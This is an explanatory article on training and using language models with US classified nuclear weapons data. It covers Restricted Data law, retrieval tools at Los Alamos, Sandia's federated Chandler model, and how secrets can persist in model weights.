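# Training frontier models on classified nuclear weapons data

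## What counts as a nuclear secret, and how a language model absorbs one

Restricted Data is the legal category that protects most of what the United States government knows about making nuclear weapons. Three laboratories have built up an archive of it over eight decades. An operator could use that archive with a large language model, the kind of system behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT, in two ways. The operator can place a classified document in the model's input when someone asks a question, or train the model on classified documents, which changes the model itself. A model trained that way may itself become a nuclear secret, and one that is hard to handle because nobody can point to where in the model the secret is stored. As far as the public record shows, nobody has confirmed training a commercial frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models that companies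 sell) on Restricted Data.

### Restricted Data and the born secret doctrine

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium); or the use of that material to produce energy. Data leaves the category only when the government declassifies it or moves it to another one. "All data" is meant literally, and energy production includes civil power stations. In practice, the Department of Energy, which inherited these powers from the Atomic Energy Commission, narrows the category. Its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), presume that basic science, civilian power reactors and the general effects of nuclear explosions are unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs, the weak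 points of American weapons and the critical steps in making nuclear material are classified.

Data that fits the definition is Restricted Data from the moment it originates, without anyone having to classify it, as Arvin Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information*. Classification officers call this "born classified"; the more common name is "born secret." When Congress passed the first version of the Act in 1946, it worried that a new discovery in atomic energy might be so important that it had to be controlled immediately. The rule also applies outside government, so a private citizen could in principle write down Restricted Data at home and then lack the clearance to keep it. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut passages from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 printed copies. The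 only publisher that has refused such a request and ended up in court is *The Progressive*, in 1979. The article's writer had neither a clearance nor access to Restricted Data, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*. The government eventually dropped the case.

It is debatable how firmly the doctrine holds today. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, new information that fits the definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until the director of the department's Office of Classification rules on it, and the director may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. If private people generate the information without a government contract, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must decide in writing whether to classify it. Quist, commenting on an earlier version of these rules, thought them hard to reconcile with the statute, under which such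 information is classified automatically and officials can only declassify it. He dates the first written decision on private information to June 2001, for work on separating isotopes with lasers. A book review from the Federation of American Scientists calls the policy "constitutionally questionable". The dispute matters much more for a company with no government contract than for a laboratory working with its own archive, where the documents are already marked.

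### How other secrets differ

Ordinary classified information, from war plans to the names of informants, is classified under a presidential order, not a statute. Under Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), information becomes classified only when an authorised official decides to classify it. The government must own, have produced or control the information, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The official also sets an end date, ten years away by default and up to 25 for more sensitive information, with exceptions that include key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. The order forbids indefinite classification, but it leaves Restricted Data to the Atomic Energy Act, which sets no date for release. A report from 1955 therefore remains Restricted Data until an authorised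 person removes it from the category.

Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. Soldiers who handle nuclear weapons need to know things such as where the weapons are and what they can do, and the 1954 Act let the Energy and Defense departments jointly move information about the military use of weapons, but not their design, out of the stricter Restricted Data category. Quist notes that this opened the information to people with only an ordinary military clearance. The United States still applies the stricter rules when dealing with foreign governments, and may share the information with them only under a formal agreement for cooperation.

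A classified nuclear document therefore carries two labels. The level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) reflects how much harm disclosure would do, with Secret meaning "serious damage to the national security". The category shows which body of law applies. Secret/Restricted Data, which classifiers shorten to S/RD or SRD, combines a level and a category. In June 2026 NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, announced a Secret/Restricted Data cloud environment set up with Amazon Web Services. Someone could train a model in a cloud that is allowed to hold such data, but the existence of the cloud is not evidence that anyone has.

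To see Restricted Data, a person also needs a clearance and a need-to-know. For a clearance, the U.S. Congress requires an investigation of the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and a finding that access will not endanger the common defence and security. The Q clearance is the full version; the Atomic Energy Commission later added a limited one, the L clearance, for Confidential atomic information. The White House defines need-to-know as an official determination that the person requires specific classified information for an authorised government task, so a chemist with a Q clearance may not read a file on warhead vulnerabilities unless such a task requires it. The need-to-know practice dates from the Second World War. Quist traces it to civilian science administrators who wanted to convince the armed services that professors could keep a secret, and General Groves then enforced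 it throughout the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

A company cannot get nuclear weapons data through a Department of Energy access permit. The department issues these permits to businesses that want Restricted Data for civil purposes, but under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976), they exclude everything about the design, manufacture or use of weapons, and each employee still needs a clearance.

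### The laboratories and their archives

Contractors run the three weapons laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts needed for a usable weapon. Broadly, their archives hold the results of past nuclear tests, design and engineering reports, and the output of computer simulations. The test results are irreplaceable because the United States has not carried out a full-scale nuclear explosion since 1992. Everything the laboratories have learned since then comes from simulation, smaller experiments and re-examining old records.

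Much of the rest was never written down. *Transforming learning* (2026), by Jill Gibson, a communications specialist at Los Alamos, quotes a retired test director who told her that knowledge used to pass from one brain to another and that "now a lot of it is gone". The laboratory has recorded more than 100 videos of experts, many of them close to retirement. A newcomer to weapons design physics needs five to ten years to become truly productive, and the main course for designers lasts three years at up to 20 hours a week. Universities cannot shorten this training, because the specifics of how the weapons work cannot leave a secure setting. A Los Alamos team designing a new warhead, the W93, put its introductory material into a single online package and estimates that this saves each new employee 55 hours of searching.

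Those figures show why a language model is appealing. Like a new graduate, a model trained on public text may be excellent at physics but has had no access to the archive.

### Weights and training

A language model consists of a list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Large models have billions of weights, and the largest have more than a trillion. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and, given any sequence of tokens, computes a probability for each possible next one. To write an answer, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats.

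Training sets those numbers. The training program takes a piece of real text and checks, position by position, what probability p the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty at each position, called the loss, is −ln p: close to zero if the model had the right token at near certainty, and large if it had all but ruled the token out. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight w, which shows whether a slightly higher w would have made the loss larger or smaller. Every weight moves a small step in the helpful direction:

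w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss averaged over a batch of text and η is a small number that fixes the size of the step. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens of general text and code. A base model is the commercial or open model that comes out of such work and from which someone then makes a specialised version.

Specialising a model uses the same arithmetic. In continued pretraining, an engineer trains it on a large body of raw text from one field, such as a laboratory's entire report collection. Fine-tuning, in the narrower sense, uses a smaller, more carefully prepared set, often questions paired with good answers. Either method produces a nuclear-trained model if the text is Restricted Data.

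### One sentence, followed through

Take an invented sentence and pretend that it is secret: "The canteen in Building 12 serves lentil soup on Thursdays."

With retrieval, the sentence stays in a document store. A program splits the stored documents into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When an employee asks what the canteen serves on Thursdays, the program converts the question into an embedding, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings, and pastes them into the prompt above the question. The model can then read the sentence in its input and answer "lentil soup". Its weights do not change. If an administrator deletes the document and its index entry, the model can only guess the next time someone asks.

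Retrieval also suits need-to-know rules, because the program can check who is asking before it fetches anything. The prompt, the answer and any log of the conversation then contain the secret. The operator has to protect these records like the original, but someone can find and erase them.

With fine-tuning, the sentence goes into the training set. Suppose the base model has 70 billion weights and, after the words "The canteen in Building 12 serves", gives "lentil" a probability of one in a thousand. The loss at that position is about 6.9. The training program calculates how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts them all slightly, one perhaps from 0.0312 to 0.0313 and another by far less. After enough repetitions, "lentil" has a probability of 0.9 and the loss has dropped to about 0.1. The model can now produce the sentence without the document in its prompt, and might also correctly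 answer a question worded quite differently.

Searching the model's file for "lentil" would not find the sentence. Whatever remains of it is a slight shift in billions of numbers, which also store what the model learned from every other document in the training set, including its French and algebra. The program usually averages the slopes over many passages before it takes a step, so even a complete before-and-after record of one weight would not show which document moved it. A sentence that appears once in a large training set may leave nothing that anyone can recover, though researchers have recovered other training text word for word from finished models. This is called memorisation, and only experiments can show how much of it has taken place in a given model.

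An adapter is a small set of additional weights that an engineer trains while keeping the original weights frozen. The program adds them in when it runs. In the most common design, a large grid of weights W stays fixed and the program uses W + BA, where B and A are two long, thin grids. For a W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, about 67 million weights, an adapter of width 16 needs 262,144 numbers, or about 0.4 per cent as many. B and A then hold what the model learned from the classified documents. An operator can store the adapter file in a safe, load it only for certain users, or delete it to restore the original model. A laboratory could keep a separate adapter for each compartment of secrets, but the documents used to train any one adapter would still blend together, as they do in the full model.

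Distillation can also pass the sentence to another model. An engineer puts thousands of questions to one model and trains a second model on the answers. If one of those answers mentions lentil soup on Thursdays, the second model may learn it, although nobody gave it the document and its developer may not know the document existed.

### From documents to weights

The rules for nuclear secrets were developed for paper documents. An official trained in classification marks a report on its front page and at the top and bottom of every page inside, and a custodian locks it up. If a member of the public asks for it, the Code of Federal Regulations calls for a line-by-line review, in which officials decide what to withhold and what to release. When nobody needs the report any longer, someone shreds it. A file of weights can also go into a vault, and the drive that holds it can carry a label, as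 the rules already require for discs and flash drives. But a reviewer who opened the file would find only numbers, and deleting it to remove one secret would destroy everything the model can do. It is unclear whether anyone can review weights, or remove a single secret from them and keep the rest.

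## Using classified documents without training on them: o3 and Terrier at Los Alamos

Los Alamos has two systems that use a language model with classified material, and no public account of either describes training the model on that material. One is a copy of o3, a commercial OpenAI model that works through problems in steps before answering, which runs on the Venado supercomputer. The other is Terrier, a chat tool for searching the laboratory's historic weapons documents.

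### o3 on Venado

The installation stems from a January 2025 agreement between OpenAI and the national laboratories. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would work with Microsoft to put "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado for researchers at all three weapons laboratories. For the nuclear security work, OpenAI promised a selective review of use cases and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances.

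An OpenAI representative brought the model's weights to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Scientists first used the system for a wide range of research, but the laboratory then moved the Venado supercomputer to a classified network, which cut off a number of projects under way. The move was complete by 28 August 2025, when Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on that network and would be used for work such as studying how plutonium ages and safeguarding against biological threats.

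Employees asked the model questions from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Vox that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

It is less clear what o3 can read. Keating writes that the move to the classified network gave it access to highly sensitive data about nuclear weapons. That could mean staff paste documents into the prompt, a program fetches files for the model, or only that the model and the data are on the same network. Grider also showed Keating a robotic library of magnetic tapes holding nuclear data too sensitive for an accessible network, so o3 does not have access to at least some of the archive.

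Neither the laboratory nor NNSA mentions any change to o3's weights. The Vox article describes the records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests as "now training data for artificial intelligence", but this is weak evidence that anyone has trained o3 on those records. Keating does not name the model, and he goes straight on to discuss simulation. He may have meant the small, specialised models that physicists often train on measurements, or he may have used "training data" loosely.

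It is also unclear which models run on Venado today. In its version of the August announcement, NNSA (2025) wrote "o-series" models where the laboratory wrote o3. A February presentation by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) mentions a Los Alamos and Nvidia system "with classified Open AI models" but doesn't name them. "Classified" probably refers to the network, though a reader could take it to describe the models. As far as the public record shows, o3 is the newest model anyone has named on Venado, although OpenAI has since released better ones.

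The laboratory's next classified machine, Mission, will have separate hardware for running models and for training them. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) schedules delivery of Starlight, the part for running frontier models, for November 2026. Sandstone, whose purposes include training models with more than 500 billion weights, should follow in September 2027, and classified production work should begin in March 2028. In July 2026, the laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) still put Starlight's arrival before the end of the year. The laboratory does not say in either document what data it would use to train models on Mission.

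### Terrier

Terrier started as a search engine for records that the laboratory kept in separate places. They include historic documents from Los Alamos and from Rocky Flats, the closed Colorado plant that made most of the plutonium cores for American weapons. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) explains that the team first interviewed weapons experts and drew up a knowledge graph, a map of weapons concepts and their connections, which it could use to index each document. Tiffany Clendenin, who manages the programme, says that people would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index eight decades of documents. The team therefore uses software to turn scanned pages into text, and language models to write summaries and pick out keywords, which experts can review. By January 2026 it had launched a chatbot that searches more than two million documents.

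Bartman says that a question about weapons design brings up results from relevant documents in Terrier, whereas ChatGPT would write a general answer. Terrier appears to be somewhat more than a search engine, however. *Revealing Hidden Data at Scale Using AI*, a set of slides from March 2026 (Ham, 2026), shows a tool in which users chat with their data and get answers with links to the source documents. Ham lists "preventing hallucinations" (statements that a model makes up) among the project's challenges, which suggests that Terrier also writes text of its own instead of only returning passages from the archive.

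Neither author mentions training the chat model on the documents. Ham advertises that it is "easy to swap out LLMs for chat", which suggests that the laboratory has not invested much in adapting any particular one. He does not say which model Terrier uses, but he lists "Venado integration coming soon", so Terrier may eventually use an OpenAI model to answer questions from its documents.

Terrier also uses what Ham calls "specialized models" to analyse and structure incoming documents, but these accounts do not explain how those models were made. If staff tuned even a small text-reading model on Restricted Data, Terrier would include a nuclear-trained model, even if its chat model had no such training.

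### From a stack of reports to an answer

Lawrence Livermore has built a similar system for individual projects. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026) shows its parts in order: a program that extracts text, a store of embeddings, a check of the user's identity, and a language model that receives the question and context from the documents. The paper does not give a classification for each part, but most of the classifications follow from the definition of Restricted Data, which covers the information itself, however it is stored.

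First, the program extracts the text and splits it into passages, typically of a few hundred words and often overlapping so that sentences at the boundaries keep their context. It stores each passage with a pointer to its document. Terrier also links each document to need-to-know groups at this stage. The index is a second copy of the archive, so it is as secret as the originals. The same goes for any summary or knowledge graph entry that reveals what a classified document contains.

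The program then computes an embedding for each passage, often a thousand numbers or more, and compares it with the embedding of the question, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

where q is the list for the question and d the list for a passage. With only three numbers in each, a question at (0.8, 0.6, 0) has a similarity of 0.96 to a passage at (0.6, 0.8, 0), and of 0.36 to one at (0, 0.6, 0.8). The first passage wins. An embedding contains no words, but anyone with the same embedding program could test guesses against it, so a careful operator would protect embeddings like the text.

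During a search, the program should filter out passages the user may not see before it ranks the rest. If it instead ranks all the passages, takes the best five, and then applies the user's permissions, all five may belong to a project closed to that user. The user then gets nothing, even if the sixth passage was one they could read and would have answered the question. The empty result might also hint that restricted material exists.

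The system adds the best passages to the prompt with the question, which makes the prompt classified. While the model reads it, the program keeps intermediate results for every token in memory to avoid recomputing them for each new word of the answer. For a typical open model with 70 billion weights, this cache takes up about a third of a megabyte per token, so 5,000 tokens of a secret report produce about 1.6 gigabytes of data derived from it. Some systems keep the cache for a while in case another prompt begins with the same text. On a classified machine, the operator has to clear the cache or keep it separate for each group of users.

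Finally, the model writes its answer, and the program adds links to the documents. The log and any answer that repeats classified information need the same protection as the prompt.

The program only reads the weights, so using the model does not change them. An administrator can confirm this by computing a checksum, a short value calculated from the file's contents, before and after a year of use. If the two match, no document from the archive has affected the file. A thief who copied the file would get OpenAI's model, with whatever physics it learned before delivery, but nothing from the archive. The laboratory may still have to handle the drive as classified because it has been part of a classified machine.

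### What retrieval makes easier

If a model is trained on a document, it cannot reliably use that document to help one employee while hiding it from another. With retrieval, an administrator can change a person's access and the next search will reflect it. Ham calls enforcing need-to-know Terrier's "number one mission". People still have to define the access groups, for documents that go back 80 years, and Ham lists several other bodies at the laboratory that Terrier depends on for this. If a group is too broad, the filter will show some members documents they have no need to know about.

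A report can also be deleted, though this takes more than removing one file. If a classification officer finds that a report has the wrong marking and should be restricted to a much smaller group, the administrator has to find its passages, their embeddings, the summary and any log that quotes it. That may take a day, but each of these is stored in a specific place and can be deleted. Adding a report is also easy, since the model can use it as soon as the program has indexed it.

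Citation matters more in weapons work than in most office jobs, because an engineer needs to know whether a number came from a measurement or from an estimate made in 1962. Ndum, Tao and colleagues (2026) make the same case for nuclear engineering in *RADIANT-LLM*, since safety analysts need to trace an answer to its source. A link lets the reader check the answer, but the answer can still be wrong, because the model can cite the right passage and misread it.

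Replacing the chat model is easy because the knowledge from the archive is stored in the index. The operator points the program at a new model and leaves the index alone. Changing the embedding program is more work. Embeddings from different programs are not comparable, so the operator has to process the whole archive again.

### How much it improves the answers

Los Alamos has measured the gain on a small scale. *RAG for FLAG*, a 2025 technical report, describes an assistant for FLAG, one of the laboratory's physics simulation codes. The team gave a language model access to the user manual and other documentation, then compared its answers to 40 questions they had written with those of two standard models that had no documents. The assistant got 33 right (82.5 per cent), and each of the standard models got 19 (47.5 per cent). With so few questions, the assistant's true score could be anywhere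 from about 68 to 91 per cent, but even 68 per cent is higher than chance would plausibly raise the standard models' score.

A model with the manual should beat a model without it. The seven answers it got wrong even with the documentation are perhaps more interesting, because software documentation is tidier than typewritten test reports.

The FLAG team did not include a fine-tuned model, so its result cannot show whether retrieval is better than training. A fair test would start with one base model, give one version the documents through retrieval, train another on the same documents, and ask both the same questions. It would also need different kinds of question. Retrieval suits looking up a setting in a manual. A model that has absorbed the whole record may be better at explaining why designers gave up on an approach over 20 years, although it could also make up a convincing history.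 The Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory teaches its users that retrieval adds knowledge while the model runs and fine-tuning shapes how it behaves. On that view, an operator might well want both.

### Where it falls short

Retrieval only works on documents that someone has agreed to make searchable. Carlson (2026) writes in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* that the laboratories' proprietary data is hard to share, which "limits the utility of RAG-based approaches" (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for this method). When Sandia National Laboratories presented its own retrieval tool, ATLAS, in about 2024, it similarly complained that staff had limited ability to share data between systems and people. Terrier draws on several collections at Los Alamos, but Ham lists its integration with the ESN, the classified network that links NNSA's sites,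 as still to be determined. These limits on sharing are one reason some people at the laboratories also want to train models. Si Hammond, a programme director quoted by Sandia Lab News, says NNSA will need an "enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain, AI models" on classified data.

The scans are a more mundane obstacle. In 2021 the archive held tens of millions of items, less than 10 per cent of them digital, according to *Titan on the Red* (Ali, 2021), an account of an earlier project to make the archive searchable. Of the digital documents, 2.4 million were not yet searchable. Staff could catalogue fewer than 6,000 a year, so they would have needed more than 400 years to get through them.

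Terrier has since made more than two million documents searchable, but Bartman notes that older text-recognition software often misread pages, which led to poor indexing. A misread page gets a misleading embedding, so the search misses it and the user has no way of knowing it exists. Handwriting and film are even harder to process. Scientific American reports that the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science, will search old weapons-test results along with unclassified nuclear research, some of it still in handwritten notes, on paper or on film.

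Some questions need far more text than a prompt can hold. If the average document in Terrier were 10,000 tokens long, or about 20 pages, two million of them would total 20 billion tokens. A prompt of 200,000 tokens, roughly what o3 accepts, would hold 20 of these documents, or one in 100,000. That is plenty for finding the result of a particular experiment, but very little for noticing the same small anomaly in hundreds of reports by people who never met. A model can search repeatedly and take notes, and a knowledge graph can point it towards related documents, but searching still requires knowing what to look for.

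Permissions set for each document also don't account for what a reader can work out from several documents together. A delivery schedule and a staff rota may each be harmless, but together they show when sensitive work is happening in a building. Classification officials have long dealt with this problem, which they call classification by compilation. A person might take weeks to find the right two files among thousands, while a chat tool can put them together in seconds. Even if the filter works correctly, the tool's answer may be more secret than any of the documents it used.

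Ordinary chat features can also weaken the separation between use and training. A memory feature saves notes from one conversation and adds them to the prompt in later ones. The weights do not change, but the notes form a new store of classified text that may outlast the user's need to know. User feedback can lead to training itself. Suppose that users rate the answers, and an engineer later fine-tunes the model on the highest-rated conversations. Those conversations contain passages from the archive, so the engineer has trained the model on Restricted Data, perhaps intending only to make it more helpful.

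No public account of Venado or Terrier mentions either feature. But the wider policy aims to turn the laboratories' results into training data. Jacob Wentz's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a loop in which AI helps to design experiments, supercomputers run them, and developers train models on the results. On a closed network, conversation logs are not automatically sent back to OpenAI, but the laboratory would still have to keep them out of its own training sets if it wanted the weights to stay as delivered.

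## Training on laboratory data: the Chandler model

Chandler is a language model that Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore trained together without pooling their documents. Sandia led the project and NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme paid for it. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* announced a prototype in December 2025 and said it was named after Chandler, Arizona, which the team treats as a symbolic midpoint between the three sites. As far as anyone has said, the weights of o3 on Venado stay as OpenAI delivered them, whereas Chandler's purpose is to change the weights using the laboratories' own data. Nobody has said publicly whether any of that data is Restricted Data.

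### Federated averaging

In federated learning, the documents stay where they are and the model travels. A server sends the same starting weights to each laboratory. Each one trains its copy on its own documents for a while and sends the changed weights back. The server averages the three sets, and the average becomes the starting point for the next round. Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *From Pilots to Production*, trace the method to a 2017 paper by McMahan and colleagues. For three laboratories, the usual formula is:

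w_new = (n₁/n) · w₁ + (n₂/n) · w₂ + (n₃/n) · w₃

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights that come back, n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the amounts of data at each site, and n is the total.

Suppose that Sandia and Livermore each have 100 million tokens of text and Los Alamos has 200 million (these figures are invented), and follow a single weight that starts at 0.500. After local training, it stands at 0.520 in Sandia's copy, 0.560 in Los Alamos's and 0.480 in Livermore's. The server computes

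¼ × 0.520 + ½ × 0.560 + ¼ × 0.480 = 0.530

and sends 0.530 to all three. It does the same for every other weight in the model.

If the laboratories averaged their models after every training step, the result would be the same as training on their pooled documents. Under the simple update rule, laboratory k moves from w to w − η · g_k, where g_k is the slope of the loss on its own text. The weighted average of the three results is w − η · (the weighted average of the slopes), which is the step a pooled run would take. But the laboratories would have to exchange the whole model thousands of times. In practice, each site takes many steps between exchanges, and the copies drift apart as they adapt to different documents. With too few exchanges, the averaged model can be worse than one trained on the pooled documents.

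Sandia Lab News does not mention whether the team gives more weight to the site with more data. Weighting makes no difference when each site has the same amount, but Carlson, who works on the project at Sandia, notes that the real laboratory data is unevenly divided. In the example above, a plain average would give 0.520 instead of 0.530, and each Los Alamos document would count half as much as one from elsewhere.

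The server runs at Sandia on a login node, one of the shared computers through which people reach a supercomputer. Each laboratory runs a small client program on its own login node. The client receives the weights, submits a training job to the local supercomputer's queue, and returns the result through an encrypted connection that the client opened. Most of the work ran on Nvidia's NVFlare software. Nvidia's *Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* shows that an ordinary training script needs only a few extra lines to take part in this kind of training. The paperwork may have been harder, since executives at the three laboratories first had to agree on a memorandum of understanding that covered how they would manage the data and transfer the weights.

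### The training runs

The team began with Meta's Llama 3 models, in versions with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, and later added Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, with 30 billion. Anyone can download these models, subject to the developer's licence, so the laboratories could train them without involving a company. The models are much weaker than the best commercial models of 2026.

Carlson describes two datasets. The first is about 2 billion tokens of papers posted since January 2024 on arXiv, a public archive of scientific papers. Llama 3's own training data stops in December 2023, so it includes none of them. Because the papers are public, the team could also train a model on all of them on one machine and compare it with the federated model. The second dataset is what Carlson calls "actual data from three labs". Sandia's initial share was about 150 million tokens. If a report averages 10,000 tokens,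 that is 15,000 reports, far fewer than the two million documents in Terrier but 750 times as much text as fits in a 200,000-token prompt.

The published training times are all for the arXiv papers, which the team split three ways. Each run was continued pretraining that went through its text twice:

| Model size | All papers on one machine | Sandia's third only | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
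| 8 billion weights | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion weights | 38 hours | 12 hours | unfinished |

(The largest model trained faster than the middle one because the team gave it 64 chips instead of four.)

With three sites working at once, an ideal federated run would take about as long as training on Sandia's third alone. The real runs took 4 hours longer for the small model and 13 hours longer for the medium one. Over eight rounds, each exchange added roughly half an hour for the small model and more than an hour and a half for the medium one. Some of that was time in a supercomputer's queue, which Carlson's figures can include. The server also has to wait for the slowest site before it can average anything, and the machines had different chips.

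Carlson lists three machines for the timed federated runs: Sandia's Hops and El Dorado, and Livermore's RZAdams. These tests may therefore have assigned Los Alamos a share of the papers without using a Los Alamos computer. For the prototype itself, Sandia Lab News reports that researchers at all three laboratories opened connections and started the software.

The developers of Torchtitan, the program that did the local training, changed it so often that the team had trouble keeping a working version. Saving and converting the model was unreliable, and jobs on the AMD chips that Livermore uses frequently timed out. The server and clients must stay connected for the whole run, although they are idle for almost all of it, and a lost connection can stop the training. Carlson wants software that tolerates looser timing and saves its state so that a failed run can resume.

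Memory was the first bottleneck, since login nodes have little of it and other people are using them. Carlson says one copy of the 70-billion-weight model takes up about 130 gigabytes in "float32", a format that uses 32 bits, or four bytes, per number. Kotevska and colleagues repeat this, but it must be a slip, because 70 billion numbers at four bytes each take up 280 gigabytes. The figure fits 16-bit numbers, which would take up 140 billion bytes, or 130 gigabytes in the binary units that computers often report. A server holding three incoming copies and their average would need about 520 gigabytes at 16 bits and more than a terabyte at 32. Nvidia and other developers have since changed their software to compress the weights in transit and stream them from files, and Carlson no longer considers memory a bottleneck.

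### How good the model is, and what it was trained on

The arXiv test was meant to show whether a federated model is as good as a pooled one, but the laboratories have published only the times, not scores. Carlson reports that performance improved when the team added reinforcement learning, but he does not say by how much. In this method, the model writes answers, a second model grades them, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. It cost much more than plain training.

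A separate project on four of the Department of Energy's open-science supercomputers offers some evidence that the method works. Kotevska and colleagues describe fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on chemistry questions, with each site given a different kind of task, such as predicting reactions or the properties of molecules. Over eight rounds, the loss on test questions fell from 1.39 to 0.37, which means that the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 25 per cent to about 69 per cent. The shared model also beat every model trained at a single site. That is encouraging for laboratories with different specialities, though prepared chemistry questions are much tidier than an archive of old reports, and beating a single-site model is easier than matching one trained on all the sites' data together.

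The classification of the laboratory data is harder to establish. Kotevska and colleagues, who include members of the Sandia team, write that the system was installed on classified machines, including El Capitan at Livermore, and that the laboratories then used it to train models on "proprietary data" from all three sites. They also mention a "classified portion" of the work that outsiders cannot reproduce. Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* describes the purpose as building models for "ND applications", where ND almost certainly stands for nuclear deterrence.

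A classified machine can process unclassified files, however, and elsewhere in their paper Kotevska and colleagues list "proprietary" and "classified" as separate kinds of data. Even so, some of the later runs probably used classified text, and text about nuclear weapons at these laboratories would often be Restricted Data. If so, a model trained on classified nuclear weapons data already exists, built on an open model instead of a commercial frontier one. This is an inference from the choice of machines and the project's purpose, and no official has confirmed it.

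### The case for training

The laboratories want to train models because the available ones lack their knowledge. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project, told Sandia Lab News that commercial models often fall short on questions that matter to NNSA's mission because their developers cannot access the specialised data. Retrieval provides that knowledge only if the user is allowed to see the documents. If an engineer at Livermore runs into a problem that Sandia solved in 1985, but the report cannot leave Sandia, a search at Livermore finds nothing. Carlson proposes sharing the model without the data, so that Livermore can use what the model learned from the report while the report stays at Sandia. The project's larger aim is to shorten weapons modernisation programmes, which take more than a decade.

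Si Hammond, an NNSA programme director, expects the agency to keep training and retraining models on classified data, and he called federated training a critical tool for doing so at reasonable cost. He was describing a future need, so his statement is not evidence that classified training had taken place by December 2025. Retraining is also one of the main drawbacks of this approach. When the team moved from Llama to Nemotron, it could not transfer what the Llama model had learned and had to train the new model from the beginning. With retrieval, it could have kept the same index.

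The strength of the argument depends on why the documents cannot be shared. If the cause is incompatible computers or slow approvals, a joint search service might be enough. It could send the engineer's question to an index at each laboratory, which would return only the passages that the engineer may read. If the cause is the need-to-know rule, a model that reveals the Sandia report's findings to the engineer bypasses that rule. The case for training is strongest where useful knowledge, such as which materials tend to cause problems after 30 years, is spread thinly over thousands of reports and nobody needs any particular one. The laboratories have not published a test of Chandler on questions of that kind.

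### What the exchanged weights carry

Sandia Lab News describes the laboratories as sharing only weights, "without explicitly exchanging the datasets themselves". The qualifier "explicitly" is needed because the weights depend on the data. The server has both the weights it sent to Los Alamos and the weights it received back, so subtracting one from the other gives the exact change that training on the Los Alamos documents made to the model.

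The other laboratories see less, but they can still infer something about each other's weights. In the earlier example, Los Alamos knows that it sent 0.560, that its share was half, and that the average was 0.530, so it can work out that the other two sites averaged 0.500. It cannot tell that Sandia sent 0.520 and Livermore sent 0.480, though with only two participants it could have calculated the other's number exactly. The team also tried swarm learning, in which a randomly chosen laboratory does the averaging instead of a central server, so each laboratory would sometimes see the others' individual weights.

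Experiments are needed to determine how much text anyone could recover from such numbers. Kotevska and colleagues accept that shared updates can leak training data, and they list measuring this leakage in large deployed systems as an unsolved problem. The size of the file is not reassuring, because Sandia's 150 million tokens come to perhaps 0.6 gigabytes of plain text and the weights of the largest model are more than 200 times bigger.

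Secure aggregation and differential privacy can reduce the leakage. In secure aggregation, each site adds random numbers to its weights, and these numbers cancel out in the total, so the server learns only the average. In differential privacy, the training program limits the influence of each document or site and adds random noise to hide what remains. The noise tends to make the model worse, and Kotevska and colleagues note that researchers have tested the improved versions only in controlled settings, not on deployed systems of this size. For Chandler, they say only that controls and release reviews manage the remaining risk.

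Researchers developed these methods with cases like hospitals in mind. A hospital wants to hide each patient's record but share the general lesson, such as what a tumour looks like on a scan. In weapons design, the general lesson may be the secret. The Sandia team hopes for a model that will understand the data without memorising or replicating it. Such a model would not reproduce the wording of a report, but it could still disclose a classified design principle by explaining it in new words. That may be acceptable among people with the right clearances on a classified network, but the laboratories cannot treat the weights as less sensitive than the documents merely because no document crossed the network.

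### NNSA's wider plans

On 1 December 2025, a week after the executive order that launched the Genesis Mission, NNSA (2025) also issued a request for information inviting model developers, cloud companies, universities and others to propose long-term collaborations. NNSA wanted to speed up nuclear weapons development and improve proliferation monitoring, and the request mentions "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering".

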